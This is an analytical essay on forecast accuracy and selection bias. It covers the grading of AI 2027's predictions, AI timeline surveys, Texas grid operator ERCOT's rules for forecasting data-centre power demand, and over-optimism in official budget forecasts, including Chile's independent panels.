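The AI Futures Project has scored its scenario *AI 2027* against events. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that speed, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

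| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, from a start of 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which grew roughly as the scenario described. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The team averaged within categories and then across them, which gives 58–66%. It chose this method because it considers compute a less informative sign of progress than capability. Both methods are defensible, and the one the team chose makes its scenario look less accurate.

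Whether progress appears on schedule or about a third slower than forecast also depends on which forecast the team is grading. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the project's April 2025 timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the team had circulated, which contained an error.

The worst category was "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so the grade shows almost no progress, even though the corrected estimates rise over the year.

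Uplift is also hard to measure. A later METR study found that AI sped up coding by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 company survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of a factor of 4, which may well be too high.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo used a figure of about 75%. The team had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench prediction that had missed, and its late-2025 compute predictions. It had also started grading public and internal uplift separately. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore reflects changes in the scoring as well as new data. The largest error was now in the prediction about public concern, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure.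 It may be right, since respondents to the poll it used name only the country's most important problem. But graders are more likely to question a measure when the result is bad.

Verbal predictions leave more room for judgement. The project rated most of them as on pace, including one that AI agents would impress people but struggle to gain widespread use. It also recorded clear misses. The scenario predicted that the leading American companies would be three to nine months apart, but they were within about two months of one another. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort, but there was no sign of this by mid-2026. One reader objected that the prediction that companies would update models "frequently" was hard to prove wrong because the scenario didn't define the word.

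A scenario is also odd to grade as a forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that AI 2027's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. If that median was sound, events had about an even chance of running slower than the scenario, so progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace is weak evidence that Kokotajlo was biased towards early dates.

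### Compute, spending and cost

Spending forecasts have more often been too low than too high. The XPT superforecasters expected much less spending on training than companies had reached a year later. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. According to the report's *Predictions*, its staff graded this a miss after a year, but it later came true. A one-year deadline means that a forecast can be right about the trend but count as a failure because it was slightly early. The report's staff defend the deadline because without one there is no date by which a forecast can be judged wrong.

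Financial analysts have also raised their estimates repeatedly. Between March and August 2026, they increased their consensus forecast for Micron's memory-chip (DRAM) revenue by 16.5% for fiscal 2026 and 50% for fiscal 2027. S&P Global (2026) compares this with 2023, when estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising. These are revisions, not final results, but a long run of increases suggests that the earlier figures were too cautious, because forecasters who use all the information they have should be as likely to revise down as up.

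Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, judges that Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model was close on companies' willingness to spend and on FLOP per dollar, but assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year when it actually grew by about 200%. His retrospective is quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% annual growth reduces the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.7, and 200% growth by a factor of 243, so the model's compute requirement would be about 65 times too high by then.

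Cotra relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Alexander argues that progress on that task was slow because the task was easy and researchers had already made most of the gains. Cotra described this input as her least certain and rounded it down. Her choice made the forecast later, which is the opposite of optimistic selection, but it was as arbitrary as a choice that made the forecast earlier.

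Far fewer forecasts of AI costs can be checked against outcomes. On Alexander's figures, Cotra's model implied too high a future cost for training a system to a fixed standard, because it was roughly right about the price of compute but greatly overestimated how much compute a given ability would need. Dean's forecast that owning the equivalent of an H100 chip will cost $15,000 in 2027 can't be checked yet. The error in the tournament's hydrogen forecast shows that forecasters sometimes overestimate how quickly a technology gets cheaper.

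### Revenue and everyday use

The median respondent to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, just over half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure, compared with 70–87% for the benchmarks.

About half of the error came from the starting figure. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from a baseline of $6.4 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

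Cotra came third in the survey. She notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated almost every benchmark score but underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. People commonly think forecasters do the reverse, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical value, and Cotra felt she had done so in earlier years.

Other forecasts have been too high on revenue, at least for a while. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 account of rapid AI progress, gave a figure of about $100 billion a year for AI revenue. A forum post marking its two-year anniversary found in spring 2026 that revenue was well behind that, with OpenAI at $25 billion or more and Anthropic at $19–20 billion. Such comparisons go out of date quickly, because the AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and at that rate $20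 billion would become $63 billion in six months.

Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not how much difference AI makes to their work. Forecasts about people's behaviour have been less accurate. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about tasks that AI systems would or wouldn't manage by the end of the year. By August, after scoring them with help from AI models, she concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI systems were reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Several had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 IMO, and one had finished a Pokémon game. But she found no public example of an AI system organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising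 a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given only a 20% chance, still looked far off. She attributes these gaps to weak reliability and judgement. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

Promoters of self-driving cars repeatedly gave deployment dates that were too early. This familiar example doesn't show how common such optimism is, because people remember spectacular misses and seldom list the unremarkable predictions that came true. A fair test would require collecting every dated promise about deployment before anyone knew the results.

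### Which predictions become public

Forecasts of early dates are more likely to be published, so published forecasts are not a random sample of what people believe. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's future, gives several reasons for this bias.

People tend to state a view when they think it will surprise others, which favours very early and very late dates. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years is more likely to think it urgent, and to write a book about it, than someone who expects it in a century. Publishers probably also prefer more alarming books.

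Other biases come from the way people collect predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. A data set of AI predictions included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's. A careful researcher can fix that, but some predictions are never written down. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others may have no reason to.

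Surveys should suffer less from these effects because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and participants usually agree to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements and found that the median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier than in surveys, "at a very rough estimate". This comparison counts the whole gap as publication bias, but the two groups may also have included different kinds of people or given their views at different times.

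### Optimists who become experts

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, optimists' tendency to become AI researchers could shift forecast dates much more than publication bias does. In its data, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median other AI researcher. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside AI, perhaps by several decades.

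AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias. Part of each gap may exist because AGI researchers understand their subject better than outsiders do, or because their wishful thinking began after they joined the field. The samples are also small. The public statements made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

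The data were also compiled well before ChatGPT, and timelines have shortened so much since then that the estimate can't be applied directly to current forecasts. On Metaculus, the expected arrival of AGI went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A correction of two decades would be moderate for a 50-year forecast, but it would make a five-year wait five times as long.

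Attempts to test for this kind of selection have been small or indirect. Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had refused to answer their early-2010s survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. One conference speaker had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They followed up with 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean of their own group, the opposite of what the researchers had feared. But three answers are too few to establish anything, and the firmest sceptics were probably among the 25 who still did not reply.

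*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, looked for characteristics that predicted a person's timeline. Asking for a year instead of a probability made timelines 57% shorter, and this was the only significant effect in the model that also included demographic details. Those details don't show how optimistic somebody was before entering the field, so the study can't rule out that optimistic people are more likely to enter it.

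In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), specialists in AI research and policy estimated how likely it was that digital minds would exist by 2040, then guessed their own group's median answer. The average guess was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. The people who chose to take part may have given higher estimates than the colleagues they had in mind would have, and two respondents remarked that the result depended on who participated. Alternatively, respondents may have misjudged their colleagues' views.

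AI Digest's 2025 survey gives the most direct evidence on whether self-selected optimists forecast badly. Its respondents came mostly from the publication's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those with the shortest timelines made more aggressive benchmark forecasts. They scored slightly worse than the others on benchmarks related to AI research, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The XPT likewise found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks, so short-run accuracy doesn't yet help identify whose long-term forecasts are right.

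Surveys and prominent public statements still differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. 80,000 Hours considers those leaders too optimistic in the past, but also among the most accurate about recent progress. AI researchers in general have been too pessimistic. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Company leaders have therefore sometimes been more accurate than researchers in general, even though they need investors and so have the strongest incentive to exaggerate.

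### Why a miss does not reveal selection

A track record measures error, and selection is only one possible cause of error. Let b be the amount by which a forecaster has shifted a forecast by choosing favourable inputs, and u the amount by which events exceed a fair forecast made with the information available at the time. Then

published forecast − outcome = b − u

Only the difference is visible afterwards. If u is larger than b, a forecast that somebody deliberately inflated will look cautious.

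Suppose a company raising money in December 2024 had chosen inputs to produce a high revenue forecast. Many respondents to the 2025 survey extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but the company could have assumed fourfold growth from the newer baseline of $6.4 billion, which gives $25.6 billion. That forecast would have been 60% above the survey's median but still 16% below the outcome, so anyone grading it a year later would have counted it as an underestimate.

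An unbiased forecaster can also be too optimistic. *AI 2027* predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, but so did the median respondent to the 2025 survey, who had no scenario to defend. Many of those respondents shared the scenario's general outlook, so their similar error doesn't rule out bias in *AI 2027*, but it makes an honest mistake more plausible.

Scoring more questions helps only if the forecast errors are independent. In AI, one unexpectedly good generation of models can raise scores on a dozen tests, along with revenue and demand for chips. Telling a constant bias from a fast trend requires results from many different periods, including some in which progress disappoints, but AI forecasters have only a few years of scored results.

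Better evidence would come from what forecasters did before they knew the result. A grader could compare people with and without a financial stake who answered the same question on the same day, or inspect a log of the input values a team considered and rejected. Forecasters can also choose their inputs without looking at the output. The AI Futures Project tried to do this in its later 2026 update, but disclosed that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before he set some of his parameters. It also acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

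Three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for automated coding. He found this encouraging because he had guessed the parameters without first working out the results. But he chose the parameters for all three methods with an already published date in mind, so a shared bias in his guesses could have produced some of the agreement. A stronger test would have three people set the parameters separately, one for each method, before anyone ran the model.

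## Rules for forecasting data-centre power demand

Texas has the closest thing to common rules for an AI-related forecast. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's electricity grid, has to estimate data centres' power use years ahead because power lines and power stations take a long time to build. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators, reports that large projects were seeking about 474 gigawatts (GW) of connections in June 2026, roughly 90% of it for data centres. The total is more than five times the highest demand Texas has recorded. Counting every request in full would make the forecast far too high, so the rules have to set how much of each request to count.

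### Why requests exceed what gets built

Companies used to need only to fill out an information form to join the queue for a grid connection in Texas, according to KETR's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas energy business group, told the radio station that speculators were joining the queue without doing the work needed to finance and build a data centre. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, received 225 new requests in 2025, though it had designed its process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects.

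Duplicate requests inflate the total further. A developer who plans to build one 100-megawatt (0.1-gigawatt) data centre may ask about connections at three sites and build at whichever gets power first. Three utilities can then each correctly report a request for 100 megawatts, which adds up to 300 megawatts for a single data centre.

Data centres also tend to use less power than their developers asked for. Some reserve capacity for later expansion, and the equipment in a building rarely all runs at full power at once. The expected demand from a request is therefore roughly

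MW requested × probability that the site is running by that date × peak use as a share of the request

The last two terms are realisation rates. A duplicate lowers the probability term, since at most one of the three sites will open.

### The 2025 discounts

ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) separates power requests backed by a signed agreement and a financial commitment from those backed only by an "officer letter", in which an officer of the utility vouches for the project. ERCOT published one forecast using the utilities' figures as received and another that delayed every project by 180 days, counted 49.8% of the power requested for data centres (except cryptocurrency mines), and then counted 55.4% of what remained of the officer-letter requests.

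| Request for 100 MW | Amount counted |
|---|---|
| Data centre with an officer letter | 100 × 0.498 × 0.554 = 27.6 MW |
| Data centre with a signed contract | 49.8 MW |
| Factory with an officer letter | 55.4 MW |
| Factory with a signed contract | 100 MW |

The same factors applied to every utility, so a utility couldn't raise its forecast by being more optimistic about its own customers' chances, though it could still do so by reporting more requests. The rule also treated every signed contract as certain to result in a working site, a strong assumption in an industry where companies often change their plans.

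ERCOT calculated the 49.8% by comparing each site's peak consumption with the power its developer had requested, using data centres that came into service between 2022 and 2024. Some had been open for only a few months when ERCOT published the forecast in April 2025, and data centres usually take several years to fill up, so the figure may be too low for a mature site. Most of the projects were also planned before the rush to build for AI. A site that trains AI models around the clock may use more of its capacity than one that stores files for businesses.

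The way ERCOT averaged the sites could matter as much as their age. ERCOT describes the figure as the average peak consumption "per site", which may mean that each site counts equally. If so, nine 20 MW sites peaking at 45% of their request and one 300 MW site peaking at 93% would average 49.8%, even though the ten sites together would use 75% of the power requested. If larger sites do use more of their capacity, a factor based mainly on small sites would badly underestimate demand from a queue full of very large ones.

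There are also reasons to think 49.8% is too high. Developers who join a crowded queue may ask for more than their predecessors did, in case they get only part of it. A published discount gives them another reason to exaggerate, because a developer who expects ERCOT to count half of a request can ask for twice as much. A factor measured before the discount existed may therefore no longer be accurate once it applies.

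The 55.4% is the share of officer-letter projects due in 2024 that had started taking power. It covers one year and counts projects instead of megawatts. It also partly double-counts the 180-day delay. If every project opened 180 days late and due dates were spread evenly over 2024, only about 75% would have opened by the start of April 2025. ERCOT would have counted the rest as failures and also applied the 180-day delay to future projects. The combined adjustment may therefore be too large, although 55.4% is low enough to suggest that some projects had failed or faced much longer delays.

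ERCOT said it would update the factors as more projects opened. That makes them easier to correct than a discount based on judgement, as long as someone keeps collecting the data.

### How a reporting rule produced 368 GW

In April 2026, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast in which peak demand reaches 367,790 MW in 2032. Its base forecast, which covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar and existing large users, rises only from 98,087 MW in 2026 to 111,318 MW in 2032 (Sinha, 2026, *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth*). The other 256,472 MW, or 70% of the 2032 total, came from projects that utilities had reported.

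State law required ERCOT to use the utilities' figures. Utility Dive attributes the requirement to Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users, while ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026) traces the forecasting method to House Bill 5066. Utilities reported their projects under common criteria, but ERCOT counted the reported megawatts without the kind of discount it had used the year before. It needed approval from the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, to apply one.

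ERCOT described the forecast in its press release as "not a prediction of what will be built", and Vegas said it was higher than the growth ERCOT expected. ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told the regulator that ERCOT had concerns about using the figures to plan power lines or judge whether the state would have enough power.

The 2025 factors give a rough idea of how much the missing discounts mattered. The table applies them to all 256,472 MW, as if every project were a data centre, and ignores the 180-day delay.

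| Treatment of the reported projects | Peak demand in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Count in full | 367,790 MW |
| Treat all as having contracts (49.8%) | about 239,000 MW |
| Treat all as having only officer letters (27.6%) | about 182,000 MW |
| Leave out | 111,318 MW |

A uniform reporting rule can make a forecast more optimistic if it standardises what utilities count but not how they account for the chance that it will be built. Even if every utility reports honestly and in the same format, the total will still include thousands of megawatts of demand from data centres that nobody will build.

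The undiscounted figure is of some use as a record of what developers want, and an engineer worried about blackouts might prefer a high forecast to a low one. But if the state built lines and power stations for 368 GW and the data centres never came, someone would have to pay for the unused equipment.

### Two ways to correct the forecast

On 18 May ERCOT asked the regulator to choose between two adjustments, which it set out in *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). Woodfin's *System Operations Update* (2026), a presentation to ERCOT's board, explains how each would work.

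The first would have updated the realisation rate. In 2025 utilities had given ERCOT a list of planned data centres and other large computing sites. ERCOT would use grid measurements, satellite images and its own records to check whether each site due to open by 1 March 2026 had done so. It would then apply the resulting rate to the computing projects in the new forecast.

The second, which ERCOT recommended, would count only projects that passed a new sorting process called Batch Zero. The forecast would include the base forecast, medium-sized projects, and projects ready enough to qualify as "base load". "Studied load" covers less advanced projects, for which ERCOT still has to work out how much power the grid can supply. The rest would have to wait for a later batch.

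ERCOT argued that past success rates reflect only past projects, whereas Batch Zero would determine which power lines the state builds. It also pointed out that the industry had examined the Batch Zero criteria more closely than those behind the preliminary forecast. The regulator agreed on 18 June. Commissioners said the choice would ground planning in "actual numbers", according to ERCOT's monthly review for June (ERCOT, 2026).

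This is partly right. A project with a guaranteed connection is more likely to get built than one without, so a forecast that determines where the lines go is partly self-fulfilling. But Batch Zero replaces a measured probability with a category. As Woodfin describes it, there is no discount for base-load projects that fail or use less power than they requested, and no weight for studied load, some of which will probably come online by 2032.

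The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the provisional results from September 2026.

| Category | Projects | Power requested | Share counted in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | all |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | none |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | none |

The two errors could cancel out. If base-load projects peak at 49.8% of their requests, the forecast overcounts their demand by about 33 GW. The total would still be right if studied load added the same amount, which is 26% of the power that studied-load projects requested. Nobody designed the rule to make the errors cancel, and the forecast could easily be too high or too low. ERCOT also has to avoid counting some sites twice, because base load can include data centres that are already running and therefore already in the base forecast.

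The latest figure, which Vegas gave to the senators on 29 July, is about 175,000 MW for 2032 (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). ERCOT may have reached it by adding the base forecast to the 65 GW that Vegas's slides listed that day as eligible for base load, since the sum is close to that figure. ERCOT has not officially adopted this forecast. It had expected to finish sorting projects in August, but on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT then postponed the official forecast until it could finalise the classifications. The audit was still unfinished in early December 2026.

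### What counts as a real project

To qualify as base load in Batch Zero, many developers whose projects have not yet connected must declare that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times, hired a general contractor and confirmed who will use the power. ERCOT originally planned to check documents from only a sample of projects, but after the governor's order it extended the checks to every large project in Batch Zero that had not yet connected. In a presentation to the regulator, ERCOT (2026) lists the purchase orders, contracts and bank records it might request, and says it may inspect some sites.

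Developers seeking studied-load status must also disclose any "substantially similar" requests, which should expose some duplicates. But a developer may also be considering sites in other states, and each state would still count its own request.

These requirements remove many speculative projects, though fewer than ERCOT expected. In June it thought that roughly 100 GW or more would qualify as base or studied load, but by September the provisional total was 194 GW. More projects may have been at an advanced stage than ERCOT knew, or the deadline may have pushed developers to complete the paperwork. Complete paperwork also doesn't guarantee a sound technical plan. Of the 290 technical models that ERCOT had reviewed by August, only about 18% were initially acceptable.

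Even with a common classification, companies can choose the most flattering total. The Energy Mag's *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) compares two announcements. Ionic Digital said that ERCOT had provisionally classified 466 MW of its project as base load. Cipher announced 3.2 GW of conditional classifications without separating base load from studied load. An investor could read the second announcement as 3.2 GW of secure power, when the official forecast might include much less. Requiring companies to report the two categories separately would prevent this kind of selection.

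### Scenarios and supply limits

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, uses scenarios to show how much its forecasts depend on their assumptions. In the Base Case of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the world's data centres use about 1,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2035, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. In the Lift-Off Case, faster adoption of AI and fewer bottlenecks raise the 2035 figure to more than 1,700 TWh. In the High Efficiency Case, more efficient equipment and software lower it to about 970 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, slower adoption and tighter supply lower it to about 700 TWh.

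The IEA's cases make deployment conditions explicit, whereas the Texas rules mostly leave them out. A reader can see that a forecast of 1,700 TWh depends on fast adoption, and can reject it if they doubt adoption will be that fast. But the IEA doesn't give probabilities for its cases.

The IEA's cases can still serve as a check on a local forecast. In the most expansive case, the world's data centres use 1,700 TWh in a year, an average of 194 GW. The projects in the preliminary Texas forecast would use as much if they drew an average of 76% of the 256 GW they requested. The Texas figure is for 2032 and includes some factories and other users, but these differences are far too small to make the forecast plausible.

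In 2025 the consultancy London Economics International added up regional forecasts of data-centre power demand in the United States and compared the total with an estimate of how many chips the world's factories could make by 2030. Meeting the forecasts would have taken more than 90% of the new global supply, though the country accounted for less than half of global demand for chips. If the United States got half of the new chips, they would support only about 56% of the forecast power demand.

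A supply limit is especially good at catching duplicate power requests, because a developer who requests power in three states can still install each chip only once. But it can't show which region's forecast is too high, and it is itself a forecast that depends on how fast factories expand and how much power each chip needs. Financial analysts have repeatedly had to raise their estimates for chip makers. The consultancy also did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has opposed new gas power stations and so benefits from lower demand forecasts. That doesn't invalidate the calculation, but its assumptions should be checked as carefully as a utility's.

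Electricity supply sets another limit. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy, that more than 80% of the new large projects seeking connections in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030. Local power supply and global chip supply can each hold back data centres, so a forecast should not exceed the lower of the two limits.

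Someone also has to choose the limits and realisation rates. Utilities can earn more by building more equipment, and developers want connections, so neither is neutral. Some governments give an independent panel a similar role in public budgets. ERCOT is closer to neutral than the utilities, but in 2026 it needed the regulator's approval to discount their figures.

### Results so far

The preliminary forecast was too high in the first year it could be checked. It put peak demand in 2026 at 112,000 MW, although ERCOT itself expected 90,500 to 98,000 MW that summer. Cobler reports a record of 91,308 MW on 22 July, and in late November the National Law Review still gave the all-time peak as a little over 90 GW.

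| Forecast for 2026 | Peak demand | Error against 91,308 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary forecast with reported projects | 112,000 MW | 23% too high |
| Base forecast alone | 98,087 MW | 7% too high |
| ERCOT's separate summer range | 90,500–98,000 MW | within the range |

About two-thirds of the preliminary forecast's error came from the reported projects, and the rest was already in the base forecast. Weather can change a summer peak by several per cent, and some large users cut their consumption when demand is highest. ERCOT's 2025 forecast assumed that cryptocurrency mines and similar users would halve their consumption in summer peak hours. One year is therefore weak evidence against the base forecast, but weather is unlikely to explain an error of more than 20,000 MW within months of publication.

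Demand in Texas is growing. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peaks stayed above the 2023 record for six weeks from late July. But the record has risen by only about 2.2% a year since 2023, close to the 2.1% in the base forecast. Peak demand would have to grow by more than 11% a year from now on to reach 175,000 MW in 2032, and by 26% a year to reach 367,790 MW. Even the corrected forecast therefore implies much faster growth than in recent years.

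Batch Zero has no outcomes yet. The first useful ones should come in 2027, because 23 large projects totalling 8,833 MW were due, or possibly due, to connect in the first half of that year. Counting how many open on time, and how much power they draw, would give a realisation rate for base load. But ERCOT stopped approving new connections for large data centres during the audit, so some projects will be late for reasons unrelated to their developers. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has also promised a moratorium on data centres, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). If she imposes one, demand could fall far below 175,000 MW even if every base-load project was ready to build.

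The 2025 discounts are easier to test, since ERCOT could publish the success rate it offered to calculate in May and compare it with the earlier 55.4%. Independent researchers will find it harder to test them project by project. KEDT reports that 95% of the projects in the audit answered ERCOT's questions, but by 3 December only six of more than 400 were willing to let it publish their individual answers.

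## Common assumption rules in budgets, construction and health economics

The Texas rules are too new to have much of a track record. Governments have been setting assumptions for longer in public budgets, construction and health care, where researchers can compare forecasts with outcomes, or with forecasts by people who had less at stake.

### Budget forecasts and the 3% limit

A finance ministry that forecasts fast growth can also forecast high tax receipts, which gives it less reason to raise taxes or cut spending. In 2001 the White House predicted budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it win support for long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) found similar but smaller over-optimism in official forecasts from 33 countries.

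| Average excess of forecast over outcome | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Economic growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The optimistic bias grows with the forecast horizon, perhaps because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. British and American budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP. The two countries' average deficits were about that size, so their governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear.

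Growth forecasts account for much of the error. When growth falls one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance typically falls short by about half a point. A growth forecast that is 1.8 points too high would therefore explain roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error at three years. Some of the rest may come from governments spending more than they planned. In *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, Beetsma, Busse and colleagues also found that growth forecast errors were the most important explanation for errors in European Union budget forecasts up to the pandemic.

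The Stability and Growth Pact limits budget deficits in countries that use the euro to 3% of GDP. For most of the period Frankel studied, each government still made its own growth forecast. If a finance ministry expected a deficit of 4% the next year, it could cut spending or raise taxes by 1% of GDP, which voters would notice, or it could add two points to its growth forecast, which required no spending cuts or tax rises at the time. If growth then fell short, the ministry could blame the economy for the larger deficit.

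A limit on the structural deficit, the deficit a country would have if its economy were running at its normal level, makes more economic sense because it allows borrowing in a recession. But it also requires the ministry to choose a figure for the normal level of output. Nobody can observe that level, so a government can describe almost any shortfall as temporary.

Frankel found that budget forecasts two years ahead were 0.9 points more optimistic in countries subject to the Pact than elsewhere. The differences at one and three years were smaller and could be due to chance. The extra optimism came mainly in booms, when forecasters seemed to assume that good times would last. However, the calculation did not separately account for booms in other countries, and Frankel's results show that forecasts across the whole sample were more optimistic in booms. Some of the apparent effect of the Pact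 may therefore be due to booms in general.

Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, studied 17 European countries and allowed for booms inside and outside the euro area separately. Euro membership then no longer made a clear difference to forecast optimism, either alone or combined with a boom. However, euro governments already over the 3% deficit limit made one-year forecasts that were about 1.8% of GDP more optimistic than those of other European governments with deficits that large. The gap was about 2.2% of GDP for two-year forecasts.

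Before the financial crisis, a euro government also forecast a deficit above the 3% limit two years ahead only once, yet euro governments exceeded the limit more often than those outside the euro. Private forecasters did not avoid forecasting deficits above 3%, according to Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*. This comparison comes closer to showing selection than a track record alone can, because private forecasters faced the same uncertainty without the same reason to stay below 3%. Larch, Malzubris and Busse, in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, also conclude that some governments used optimism about medium-term growth to postpone cuts or justify more spending.

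Targets don't always make forecasts more optimistic. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because its government wanted to be sure it met a balanced-budget target. Countries preparing to join the euro forecast growth too optimistically in the five years before entry, but Frankel found no such bias in their budget forecasts. His explanation is that admission depended on the deficit a country actually reported, so an optimistic forecast didn't help. After entry, the main threat was a fine for running too large a deficit, which would have made the deficit larger.

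### Chile's independent panels

Chile has had a structural budget target since 2000 and put the rule into law in 2006. The government may borrow more than the target allows only if output is below its long-run trend or the price of copper, Chile's main export, is below its ten-year trend. If either is above trend, the government has to save the extra revenue. Each year, one panel of experts sets the trend for output and another sets the trend for the copper price. Elected politicians still decide how much to tax and how to spend the money, but they can't base the budget on their own assumption that high copper prices will last.

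Frankel (2011), in *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality*, found that the copper price is the main economic input to Chile's budget forecasts, whereas growth is the main input in most countries. The rule therefore fixes the assumption that matters most, in line with the arithmetic of selection.

On average, Chile's one-year forecasts were too low by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance. The country saved most of its revenue from the copper boom of 2003–2008 and could afford to spend heavily in the recession of 2009. Frankel credits the panels with preventing the optimism found elsewhere.

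The evidence for that is weaker than the contrast suggests. The averages cover 1977 to 2009, and 23 of those 33 years came before the panels existed. South Africa, Canada and New Zealand also made budget forecasts that were too pessimistic on average, without using Chile's system. Copper prices rose for several years after 2003, and a cautious estimate of the long-run price will look pessimistic during such a rise, whoever makes it. One country's record can show that a government bound by rules is able to avoid optimistic forecasts, but not that panels would have the same effect in a country with different politics or a less volatile source of income.

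Chile's own record has since become worse. Torres (2026), of the Chilean university USS, compares the structural targets with the results.

| Structural balance | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, % of GDP | −3.9 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Result, % of GDP | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −3.7 |
| Difference, percentage points | +4.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.1 |

The four differences average close to zero because 2022 was so much better than planned, but the later misses all went in one direction and got larger. The government had also loosened the 2025 target from its original −1.1%, against which the miss would be 2.6 points. ESE (2026), a Chilean business school, shows that the same decree changed the 2026 target from −0.5% to −1.1%, and notes that the previous government had missed its targets too.

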